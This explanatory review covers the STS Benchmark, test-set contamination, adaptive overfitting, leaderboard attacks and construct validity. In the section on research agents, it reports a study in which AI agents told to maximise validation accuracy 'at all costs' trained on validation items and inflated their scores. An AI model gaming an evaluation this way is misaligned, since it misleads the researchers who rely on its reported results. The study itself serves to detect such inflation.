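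A cleaned version helps only if people switch to it. After MTEB's maintainers released STS22.v2, a user reported that the leaderboard still showed only the old Arabic results (Omartificial-Intelligence-Space, in *STS22.v2 for Arabic is not shown in MTEB leaderboard*).

Hiding the labels, as GLUE does, stops people from training on the answers but leaves the questions public. Hiding them usually comes too late for a pooled benchmark. Of the 1,379 test pairs in the STS Benchmark, 1,254 date from before 2017, and the organisers had already published the similarity scores for those pairs after each contest.

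New items each year give the strongest protection, and rating them is not expensive. At the 2012 rate of 25 cents a pair, rating 1,379 new pairs would cost about $345, or just under $1,000 if the organisers discarded the same proportion of pairs as in 2015. The bigger drawback is that scores are no longer comparable between years. New pairs may also contain old text. Many embedding models, including SimCSE, train on SNLI, the source of the 2017 English pairs, so their training data may include those sentences, though not the pairs or their scores.

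Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping private test sets alongside public ones. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI now recommends, follows this design. It has 1,865 tasks divided into public, held-out and commercial parts, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. If a model does much better on the public part than on a private part of equal difficulty, its developers have probably trained on the public items, knowingly or not.

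The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect private items. Biçici could find the discrepancies in the STS files, and Maru and colleagues could find the wrong word senses, because anyone could download the data. With a private set, everyone depends on its owner to find such mistakes. A private set may also not stay private, because to test a model that runs only on a company's servers, the owner has to send the company every question and trust it not to use them for training.

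## Using the same test set for years

Researchers who never train on test items can still get inflated scores by repeatedly checking results on the same test set and keeping the models that did well. This inflation is called adaptive overfitting.

### From one use to sparing use

Agirre's launch message allowed one use of the test part. In the first week, ECNU, the first team to reply, sent test scores for three versions of its system instead of one: 79.9, 80.2 and 81.0. This did no harm, because the version with the best test score also had the best development score. Later in 2017, the task paper by Cer and colleagues asked only for sparing use of the test part.

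Neither rule limits how often the field as a whole uses the test. Even if 500 groups each follow the rules and run one final system on it, later groups build on the methods that scored well. Some of those methods scored well partly by luck on these particular 1,379 pairs, and researchers dropped others that were just as good but had bad luck.

### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose five programs answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each gets 5 right on average, but the best of the five averages 6.8. Someone who publishes only the best result will report an average accuracy of about 68%, but the same program will average 50% on ten new questions.

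Sampling error has the same effect on good models. If a researcher tries *k* equally good versions and keeps the highest score, the result will on average be too high by about

$$\sigma\, m_k, \qquad m_k \le \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the part of the error that differs between versions, and $m_k$ is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. The value of $m_k$ is 1.9 for 20 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

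The table applies this to STS systems that all have a true correlation of 81 and whose outputs correlate at .90 with one another. The figures are points out of 100.

| Equally good versions tried | Average inflation of the best score, 1,379 pairs | Average inflation of the best score, 254 forum pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
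| 10,000 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

Someone who tries 100 versions and keeps the best will therefore come close to the 1.3 points needed for a "significant" lead over an equally good rival who tried only one. The inflation grows slowly after that, because each new record is harder to beat. The inflation is much smaller if the versions are nearly the same system. For example, the best of 100 gains only about 0.4 points if their outputs correlate at .99.

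Combining submissions that scored well can inflate a score more than picking the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a leaderboard, a public ranking that scores every submission on the same hidden labels. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that got at least half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. These lists are on average slightly better than chance on the hidden labels, and the vote adds up their small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the vote should agree with about 61% of the labels, compared with 52.6% for the best single list. On any other items, the vote is right half the time.

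An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, and split them into a training half and a test half. Their simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label and kept only those that showed the same relationship in both halves, which seemed sensible. The analyst then combined 500 of them into one classifier and measured it on the same test half. It scored over 63%, although the expected accuracy of any classifier on new examples with random labels is 50%.

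### How many items reuse requires

If someone fixes all *k* models before seeing any result, the number of test items does not need to be much larger for many models than for one. To make every accuracy score fall within *ε* of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating one model's score to within 2 points with 95% probability requires about 4,600 test items. Doing so for a thousand models at once requires about 13,200, and for a million models about 21,900.

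The formula fails when later models depend on earlier scores. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) explain that if the organisers publish exact scores, the number of items may have to grow in proportion to the number of models. Going from a thousand models to a million would then take a thousand times as many items. They found that organisers need far fewer items if they add a little random noise to each score, which limits how much anyone can learn about individual items. With their practical version of this method, the same increase in models takes about 90 times as many items.

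Dwork and colleagues (2015) describe a procedure for protecting a test set that is used repeatedly. An analyst submits a model, and a program compares its accuracy on the training data and on the test data. If the two are close, the program returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test accuracy with noise added. In the experiment with random labels, the analyst no longer got a falsely high score. When 20 of the features had a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

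### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far, so it does not need an accurate score for every submission. Their rule, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It rounds published scores to a multiple of the margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's first system gets 78.3% right, so the leaderboard shows 78. A second system gets 78.8%, but the leaderboard still shows 78 because the new score is less than a point above that. A third gets 79.4%, which raises the displayed score to 79, and a fourth gets 79.9%, which leaves it at 79. The team never learns that the second system was half a point better than the first, a difference that could easily be luck.

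This limits overfitting because accuracy can rise by a whole margin only so many times. With a margin of 1 point there can be at most about 100 new records, however many systems people submit, and all other submissions get the same uninformative reply. In the worst case, the error of the published score grows in proportion to the following quantities:

$$\text{exact scores: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: } \left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

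If the number of submissions *k* rises from a thousand to a million, the expression for exact scores becomes 32 times as large, while the one for the Ladder, with 4,000 test items, rises by about 13%.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own margin from the variation between two submissions. They replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. Only a few neighbouring teams in the top ten changed places, and the differences between most of those teams were not statistically significant.

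*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the test set is small. The Ladder also works only if the organisers keep the labels secret, so it cannot protect the STS Benchmark.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little harm. Researchers who mostly ask whether a new system clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences, are in effect following the Ladder's rule by habit.

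### New test sets for old benchmarks

The formulas describe the worst case, and people who are not trying to overfit may overfit far less. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this on two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in a thousand. They followed the original instructions to collect new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

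| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake | 97.1 | 93.0 | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
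| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues considered whether the cause was chance, adaptive overfitting, or a difference between the old and new images. Chance could explain only about 1 point on sets of this size. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from, but those models lost the least and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost recovered their original ImageNet scores.

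This reasoning cannot rule out a small amount of overfitting. If newer models are also more accurate on hard images, that advantage could hide some inflation in their scores on the old test set. Comparing scores on two random parts of the same data avoids the problem, and Kaggle contests make this possible. Teams see their scores on the public part of the test set during a contest, but their scores on the private part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner.

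Dwork and colleagues had cited gaps between public and private test scores as clear evidence of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a 2019 study by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of it. Among the best submissions, any effect of overfitting was usually less than 1 point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. In one contest, the public part of the test set had 400 items and the private part 100. In another, which used brain recordings from seven people, the organisers had divided the data by person instead of at random.

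*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives a gloomier account. It plots the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so it shows that overfitting can happen on Kaggle but not how often.

Evidence from language data is more limited. *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on a benchmark for search engines, compares how systems rank on 5,793 public queries and on 45 private ones. The system that leads on the public queries would come third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the measure. That drop could be due to overfitting or, with only 45 private queries, to chance.

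### How far the reassurance reaches

The STS Benchmark differs from these tests in ways that make overfitting more likely. Its test set has 1,379 items, compared with 10,000 in the new ImageNet set. It uses graded scores, while Roelofs and colleagues studied only classification and left open whether predicting numbers leads to more overfitting. Its gold scores are public, so researchers can check as many versions of a system as they like without anyone else knowing.

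Reusing a test set inflates the best score most when the test is very small. By 2024, people had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract visual puzzles, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If these scores had come from 10,000 independent systems, each able to solve half of such tasks, luck alone would have raised the best score to about 69%. Real entries resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

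Researchers could check the STS Benchmark directly by using the method of Recht and colleagues. They would draw new pairs from the same kinds of sources, have people rate them, and run systems from 2017 onwards on both sets. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, later systems' scores should drop more on the new pairs than earlier systems' scores. The ratings would be easy to collect, but matching the old selection procedure would take much more work.

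### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues, whose GLUE experiments showed how much scores vary between runs, also measured what happens when researchers openly break the rule. They trained 36,000 models on GLUE and two image benchmarks. In each run they picked the best of 30 combinations of settings twice, once by score on the validation set (another name for the development set) and once by score on the test set. The table gives the average test accuracy on RTE.

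| Model | Settings chosen on validation data | Settings chosen on test data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.62 | 74.88 | 1.26 |
| DeBERTa (small) | 73.08 | 74.65 | 1.57 |
| XLNet | 68.53 | 70.45 | 1.92 |
| ALBERT | 68.35 | 70.03 | 1.68 |
| BERT | 67.85 | 69.60 | 1.75 |
| MobileBERT | 66.24 | 68.12 | 1.88 |
| ELECTRA (small) | 64.97 | 66.52 | 1.55 |
| DistilBERT | 59.06 | 61.87 | 2.81 |

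Choosing on the test data raised every score by 1.3 to 2.8 points but left the order of the eight models unchanged. The order can change when only some researchers do it. If DeBERTa's developers choose on the test data and RoBERTa's do not, DeBERTa wins by 74.65 to 73.62. RoBERTa wins if neither group does, and also if both do, by 74.88 to 74.65. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival when they alone had this advantage. When all the models had it, only 2 of the 40 swapped places with a neighbour, and the differences involved were far smaller than the variation between runs.

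The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.08 to 0.18 points), where the test set was larger and accuracy was already above 92%. Fregonara and colleagues then ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen on test data did no better than the others on these images, so their small advantage was specific to the original test images.

Reusing evaluation data is common. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the developers of BERT and RoBERTa used scores on GLUE's development data to choose between versions of their models. RoBERTa's developers then reported results on that same data. GLUE's hidden labels had protected the official test set, but some of the reuse moved to the development data.

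These results support comparisons between papers that tuned in the same way, though readers often cannot tell whether they did. Fregonara and colleagues chose 30 combinations of settings at random, and a researcher who studies each result before picking the next setting could overfit more. Their study did not include tasks with graded scores, and they cite other work suggesting that overfitting may be worse there.

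### Leaderboards with many scores

Blum and Hardt's explanation depends on there being one best score, but many current leaderboards report a score for every task, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how this affects test set reuse.

Suppose model A scores 90 and 10 on two tasks, model B scores 60 and 60, and model C scores 10 and 90. B has the best average, but A is best for a user who cares only about the first task, and C is best for one who cares only about the second. Each model wins under some weighting of the tasks, so a leaderboard that serves every user has to reveal information about all three. Adding tasks greatly increases the number of possible winners. Allouah and Duchi proved that with a fixed number of tasks, the required number of test items grows with the logarithm of the number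 of submissions, as it does without adaptive reuse. If the number of tasks also grows with that logarithm, the required number of test items grows with the square root of the number of submissions. In the worst case, a modest number of extra tasks is therefore enough to remove the Ladder's protection.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks for language models, using stored results. The competing models were routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing language models. All but the last router chose at random, and the last followed the majority vote of those that had done well. The attacker saw either each new record in the overall score or the task scores of every router that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi call the final router a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The table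 shows how often that happened in 250 trials.

| Benchmark | Random routers submitted | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. With a single score, more than half the attacks succeeded on three of the four benchmarks, even when the attacker saw only new records. Attacks succeeded much less often when a clear margin was required. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut the success rate to 8.4% for a single score and 66.8% for task scores.

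Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem, since nobody builds a model from thousands of random choices and developers usually have reasons for what they try. But the paper's results weaken the argument that multi-task leaderboards can be trusted because single-score ones have held up. MTEB is a multi-task leaderboard, and many of its test labels are public.

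### Research agents that reuse a test

AI agents can now run a long series of experiments without a person, so they can reuse a test set much faster than a research group can. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu used such agents to test an explanation for the lack of overfitting. They suspected that most successful methods are easy to describe, which leaves little room for the methods to include quirks of the test items.

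An agent running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus tried to improve a model on each of eight datasets and saw the validation score after every attempt. Some runs lasted several hundred attempts. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on held-out data the agent never saw. A second agent then summarised the method in a prompt of at most 32 tokens (the word pieces that language models read), and a third agent tried to reproduce the result from only that prompt and the training data. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

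In another experiment, the first agent saw only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, a simplified Ladder that reveals one bit per attempt. It did as well on held-out data as the agent that saw exact scores. This feedback also allows a guarantee. If 7 of 50 attempts set a record, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of feedback, so the agent can end up with at most that many models. The formula for models fixed in advance then applies. With 5,000 validation items, it gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh.

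The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation data itself. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the held-out score. Some agents had trained on the validation items, which is leakage rather than adaptive overfitting. Working from the short prompts, the third agent failed to reproduce the result at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

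This test could help reviewers spot inflated results, but it may miss them if the language model saw the validation data during pretraining, since the third agent could then know the answers without reading them in the prompt. The experiments also covered hundreds of attempts by one agent, not years of work by thousands of people who read one another's papers.

### A few datasets for a whole field

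Even a test that still ranks models correctly can take up too much of a field's attention. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets AI researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and often borrowed them from other tasks. Many of the most used datasets came from a few elite institutions. The sample contained 43,140 papers, according to Koch's (2023) summary for general readers, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*.

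*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, after MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *LAND* (2026) found that the median paper in neuromorphic computing, which designs hardware and software modelled on the brain, cites only one dataset. This doesn't show that the papers all use the same dataset, but a result on one dataset is weak evidence of how a method will perform on others.

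Relying on the same datasets affects which questions researchers study. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) blames a popular dataset archive at the University of California, Irvine for drawing effort towards classification and regression at the expense of other problems. It quotes the journal editor Jaime Carbonell, who complained in 1992 that researchers measured accuracy on the archive's data "without regard to performance on a larger external task". The STS Benchmark could have a similar effect on research into sentence meaning, because a group that tests only on it has little reason to work on the kinds of text its organisers left out.

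After years of progress, scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the sixth-ranked model was 1.3 points behind the leader on the original CIFAR-10 test and 2.5 points behind on the new, harder images. The old test still put the two models in the right order, but it made the improvement look about half as large. For STS, disagreement between raters limits scores to roughly .90 to .98, depending on the file. A system near that limit can improve further only by predicting the raters' errors.

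## What a high score says about understanding language

A system that scores close to that limit predicts very well how people, on average, will rate the similarity in meaning of two short English sentences. Researchers often treat such a score as evidence of broader language understanding. Cer and colleagues call similarity of meaning "a foundational language understanding problem", and the STS Benchmark is part of GLUE, which stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation.

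Whether this reading is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Examiners might all agree on the result of a driving test in an empty car park, but the test would leave out driving in traffic. A test can also reward the wrong ability, as when a mathematics exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading. The STS Benchmark has both problems to some extent. Its short captions and headlines need little reasoning, and a system can gain points by learning the typical rating for each source. Researchers can examine validity by studying the items that strong systems get wrong and by checking whether scores predict results on other tasks that need the same ability.

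### What the best systems of 2017 got wrong

Cer and colleagues converted the scores of the top English systems to the 0–5 scale and found that about 80% were within 1 point of the gold score. They then looked for patterns in the larger errors. The table shows two of their examples, with the scores from five leading systems.

| Sentence pair | Gold score | DT_Team | ECNU | BIT | FCICU | ITNLP-AiKF |
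|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap" / "A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap" | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| "There is a young girl" / "There is a young boy with the woman" | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

In the first pair, four systems almost ignored the negation, and the fifth treated the sentences as unrelated. Cer and colleagues explain the second pair by "semantic blending", in which adding "with the woman" to "boy" moves the representation of the whole sentence closer to that of "girl".

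Word order caused the errors on the man, the dog and the canoe. Other mistakes came from word senses. "Making" food means the same as "preparing" it, but the "picture" in "picture day" is not a movie. Systems also misjudged how much details matter. People gave "The man is in a deserted field" and "The man is outside in the field" a 4, treating the difference as minor, but the five systems scored the pair between 2.8 and 3.6.

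A system can have such faults and still get a high correlation. The gold scores in the benchmark's test set average 2.6. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.5 and a system matches them exactly on 95% of the pairs. On the other 5%, about 69 pairs, people gave a 2 and the system gives a 5, as it might if it ignored every negation. Its Pearson correlation is still .91, well above that of any 2017 system. If the fault affects only 2% of the pairs, the correlation is .96. A separate score for pairs with negation would reveal the problem, but someone would have to label those pairs first, because the data files record only each pair's source.

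### Do STS scores predict results on other tasks?

The 2017 contest included a track on translation quality. It paired English sentences with Spanish translations, most of them by machine, and an expert rated how close each pair was in meaning. As a measure of quality, the data also included how much a person had to edit each translation to correct it. The correlation between this measure and the similarity ratings was only .41. Cer and colleagues point out that editing corrects every mismatch, whereas STS counts only differences in meaning. Also, more than half of the pairs scored 5, so the ratings varied little.

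The systems did far worse on this track than on English captions. ECNU's correlation with the similarity ratings fell from .85 to .34, and the correlation for BIT's best run fell from .84 to .11. The highest score, also .34, came from SEF@UHH, which came last of seven teams on the STS Benchmark. Some of the fall occurred because many systems translated the Spanish back into English before comparing the sentences, which could hide the original errors.

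Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016), in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*, tested the link more directly. They ranked 14 similarity systems on the 2012 STS data and then used them in three applications. The systems sorted 95 answers to computer science questions by how much the writers had copied from Wikipedia, decided whether two articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit* were related, and searched a larger set for a related article. They differed greatly in usefulness. On the third task, the best system found a related article 67% of the time and the worst 6%.

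Reimers and colleagues suspected that correlation gives weight to the wrong pairs. Suppose five pairs have gold scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. One system swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two, so both have a Spearman correlation of .9. A search engine that shows only the best match would pick the wrong pair with the first system and the right one with the second. Normalised cumulative gain captures this difference. It adds up the gold scores of the *k* pairs that a system ranks highest and divides by the largest total possible:

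$$\mathrm{nCG}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i^*}$$

Here $m_i$ is the gold score of the pair in position *i*, and $m_i^*$ is the gold score at that position in a perfect ranking. For *k* = 1, the first system scores 4/5 and the second scores 1.

Another measure, F1, rates how well a system picks out a particular group of pairs. If *P* is the share of its picks that are right and *R* is the share of the group that it finds, then

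$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each ranking of the systems on the STS data and their ranking on each application. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| Measure on the 2012 STS data | Copied answers | Related or unrelated | Finding a related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −.33 | .20 | −.03 |
| Spearman correlation | −.34 | .17 | −.04 |
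| Cumulative gain, top 3, 5 and 10 pairs | .50 | .38 | .34 |
| F1 on pairs below 1.5 | .50 | .72 | .61 |

Choosing a system by its Pearson correlation would have worked no better than picking one at random. The choice of measure also changed the rankings. When Reimers and colleagues ranked the 88 runs from 2012 by Spearman instead of Pearson correlation, a run moved 6.6 places on average. When they used a version of cumulative gain that gives more weight to the top of the list, a run moved 19 places on average.

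These results have limits. With 14 systems, a correlation of −.33 has a confidence interval from about −.74 to .26, so it is not evidence that better STS systems are worse at spotting copied text. Reimers and colleagues compared sixteen measures, so the best one's result is partly due to luck. The applications compared whole documents, whereas the STS data contain single sentences. Still, the systems' scores on the three applications were strongly correlated, from .70 to .91, even though one application used English and two used German. Performance on all three evidently depended on some general quality of the systems that Pearson correlation on STS data did not measure.

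Recent data on embedding models look more favourable at first. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) reports scores for 26 embedding models and ten large language models on 37 tasks from MTEB, using 500 pairs from the STS Benchmark. Calculated from those scores, the Spearman correlation across the 26 embedding models between the STS Benchmark score and the average score on other types of task is .69 for classification, .64 for retrieval (finding the right document for a query), .56 for judging whether two texts match, and .39 for clustering. The matching tasks include duplicate detection, but 24 of the 26 models scored above 98 on its duplicate questions, so that test is nearly useless for ranking them.

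Much of the agreement comes from weak models that do badly on everything. Among the ten models with the highest STS Benchmark scores, the correlation with retrieval is −.02. Jina-v5-S came first on the benchmark with 94.9 but twelfth on retrieval. SFR-2 was 23rd on the benchmark with 82.6 and first on both classification and clustering. A poor STS score was a fairly reliable warning, since nine of the ten lowest scorers were also among the twelve worst at retrieval. A good one gave almost no help in choosing between the leaders. (The retrieval tasks are small, with at most 415 documents each, so their ranking is uncertain too.)

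### Similar in what respect?

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, raise a more basic objection: that two sentences have no single degree of similarity. A sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer are alike if the question is what the person stands on, and unlike if it is what drives the board. A rater who has to give one number must decide how much each aspect matters. Deshpande and colleagues write the rating as a weighted average over aspects $c_i$:

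$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1, s_2) = \sum_i w_i \,\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}(s_1, s_2), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If the board scores 5 and the means of propulsion scores 1, a rater who weights them equally gives a 3, one who puts 80% of the weight on the board gives a 4.2, and one who puts 80% on propulsion gives a 1.8. All three understood the sentences. On this account, some of the disagreement between STS raters comes from the question itself, so more careful raters would not remove it.

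In conditional semantic textual similarity (C-STS), every item names the aspect on which to compare two sentences. The sentences are captions of similar photographs, paired and then filtered to remove pairs that shared too many words or that the embedding model SimCSE scored as too different. Crowd workers wrote two conditions for each pair, one that made the sentences similar and one that made them different. Other workers rated the similarity of each pair under each condition from 1 to 5. The dataset has 18,908 items, and the raters' agreement on a sample of 100 was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

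The large version of SimCSE has a correlation of 88.1 on the development part of the STS Benchmark, but it scored 1.9 on C-STS without further training. The design of C-STS makes a score near zero almost inevitable for any model that ignores the condition. If every pair is rated 5 under one condition and 1 under the other, such a model gives both items the same score, and the correlation is exactly 0. The low score therefore shows that SimCSE did not use the condition, which nobody had trained it to do. After training on C-STS it reached 47.5, and GPT-4 reached 43.6 with a few examples in its prompt.

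Scores rose little in the next two years. *PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by rewarding it for putting the items in the right order and reached 48.2, compared with 44.2 for GPT-4o and 42.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the C-STS development set and found discrepancies on 55% of the items. They blamed wrong labels, poorly defined conditions and an unclear task definition. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) checked 300 of the original ratings by hand and judged 23% of them inaccurate. About a third of those errors were serious, such as a high score for clearly different sentences.

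Many conditions also brought back the ambiguity they were meant to remove. About a sixth of them concern the number of something, and raters could not agree whether two dogs and three dogs are similar because the numbers are close or different because they are unequal. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the conditions, then averaged the old human ratings with new ones from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model trained on the revised data scored 73.9 on items that people had re-annotated, while the same kind of model trained on the original data scored 68.5. Both scores are far above the usual scores of under 50 on the original test labels. This last comparison is rough because the models and test items differ, but it suggests that a large part of the apparent failure on C-STS was due to noise in the data.

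Other datasets measure relatedness, which also counts opposites as close. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius use one called STR, whose makers asked people which of several pairs were more related, so they did not have to agree on what a rating of 3 means. SICK shows how far the two abilities can differ. *The Embedder's Dilemma* reports that the language model Qwen3.6-27B scores 89.6 on the STS Benchmark but 76.4 on SICK, while the small embedding model Jina-v5-Nano scores 94.2 and 91.1. A system's position therefore depends on which notion of closeness the test uses.

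### The case for one plain score

The strengths of STS are practical. Each whole number on the scale has a description, so a reader can tell what it means for a system to answer 4 where people answered 2. Annotators need no training in linguistics. In 2017 the organisers paid $1 for a batch of 20 pairs, so five ratings of a pair cost 25 cents. Testing is also easy, because researchers can compute the cosine of two embeddings without training anything further. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius give this as the reason almost all work on sentence representations reports an STS result.

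The test has also recorded real progress. On the benchmark's test set, averaged GloVe embeddings have a Spearman correlation of 58.0, the SimCSE version trained on entailment data has 84.3, and *TextME* (2026) gives 91.9 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. This rise is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, since the same models also improved on other tasks. Of the 26 embedding models in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, the two with the lowest benchmark scores were also the two worst at retrieval, by a wide margin.

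In *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures*, Herbold (2023) argues that people who need to measure how close two texts are, for example to judge a summary, should use a model trained to predict STS scores instead of common methods such as counting shared word sequences or comparing embeddings. Herbold found that such a model matched expectations of a good measure better than the alternatives. The benchmark directly tests how well a model predicts how similar people will find two sentences, so construct validity is mostly not a problem when that is the goal, but it is a problem when someone uses the same score to choose a search engine.

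### Current scores and human agreement

The highest scores of 2026 come from different versions of the test, so they need some care.

| Model | STS Benchmark, *TextME* | 500-pair subset, *The Embedder's Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|
| Jina-v5-S | – | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 88.4 | – |

All figures are Spearman correlations. The two models that appear in both columns score 1.8 and 4.8 points higher on the subset. The choice of pairs alone is unlikely to produce the larger gap, so the two groups probably also ran the models differently, perhaps with different instructions. The interval around 94.9 on 500 pairs runs from about 94.0 to 95.7.

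Even a score of 91.9 is higher than a typical rater's agreement with the others, which was at most .89 on the benchmark's files from 2013 to 2015. The best models have also reached the ceiling range of .90 to .98, where the remaining errors are hard to separate from noise in the gold scores.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave human annotators samples of 16 datasets from MTEB, a benchmark for embedding models, with 30 to 50 pairs for each similarity task. On the English similarity sets, the annotators' correlation with the gold scores was .831, and the best of 13 models reached .885. With 50 pairs, a correlation of .83 has a 95% confidence interval of .72 to .90, so the model's lead is less certain than it looks. The annotators were also a narrow group, all male NLP practitioners aged 20 to 35.

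*HUME* argues that when people agree poorly and models score well, the models may have learned to reproduce quirks of the labels. On similarity tasks, however, random error in single ratings would produce the same pattern even if the labels had no quirks. The two English raters' scores correlated with each other at .58 to .77. If the original five raters agreed about as well, one new rater would correlate with their average at .71 to .85, and a system that perfectly predicted the average of a very large group of raters would reach .93 to .97. The best model scored 88.5, a correlation of .885, between these two ranges.

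### Broad claims from narrow tests

The worry in *HUME* applies more convincingly to tasks with no settled answer. Two people who grouped academic papers by subject agreed with each other no better than chance. Their agreement with the official categories was 49.2, while the best model reached 84.6. That doesn't make the model superhuman at understanding research, although trained specialists might have agreed with the categories more often. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues propose using people's agreement to set a "validity threshold" for a test and printing it beside the scores on leaderboards. They suggest repairing or dropping a dataset if the correlation between raters is below .6.

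The lowest agreement on similarity, .58, is just under that threshold. Applying the threshold strictly would therefore remove bad data but also some graded judgements on pairs in the middle of the scale, where people disagree most. *HUME* acknowledges that some disagreement is natural and that future tests could keep it instead of reducing it to one label.

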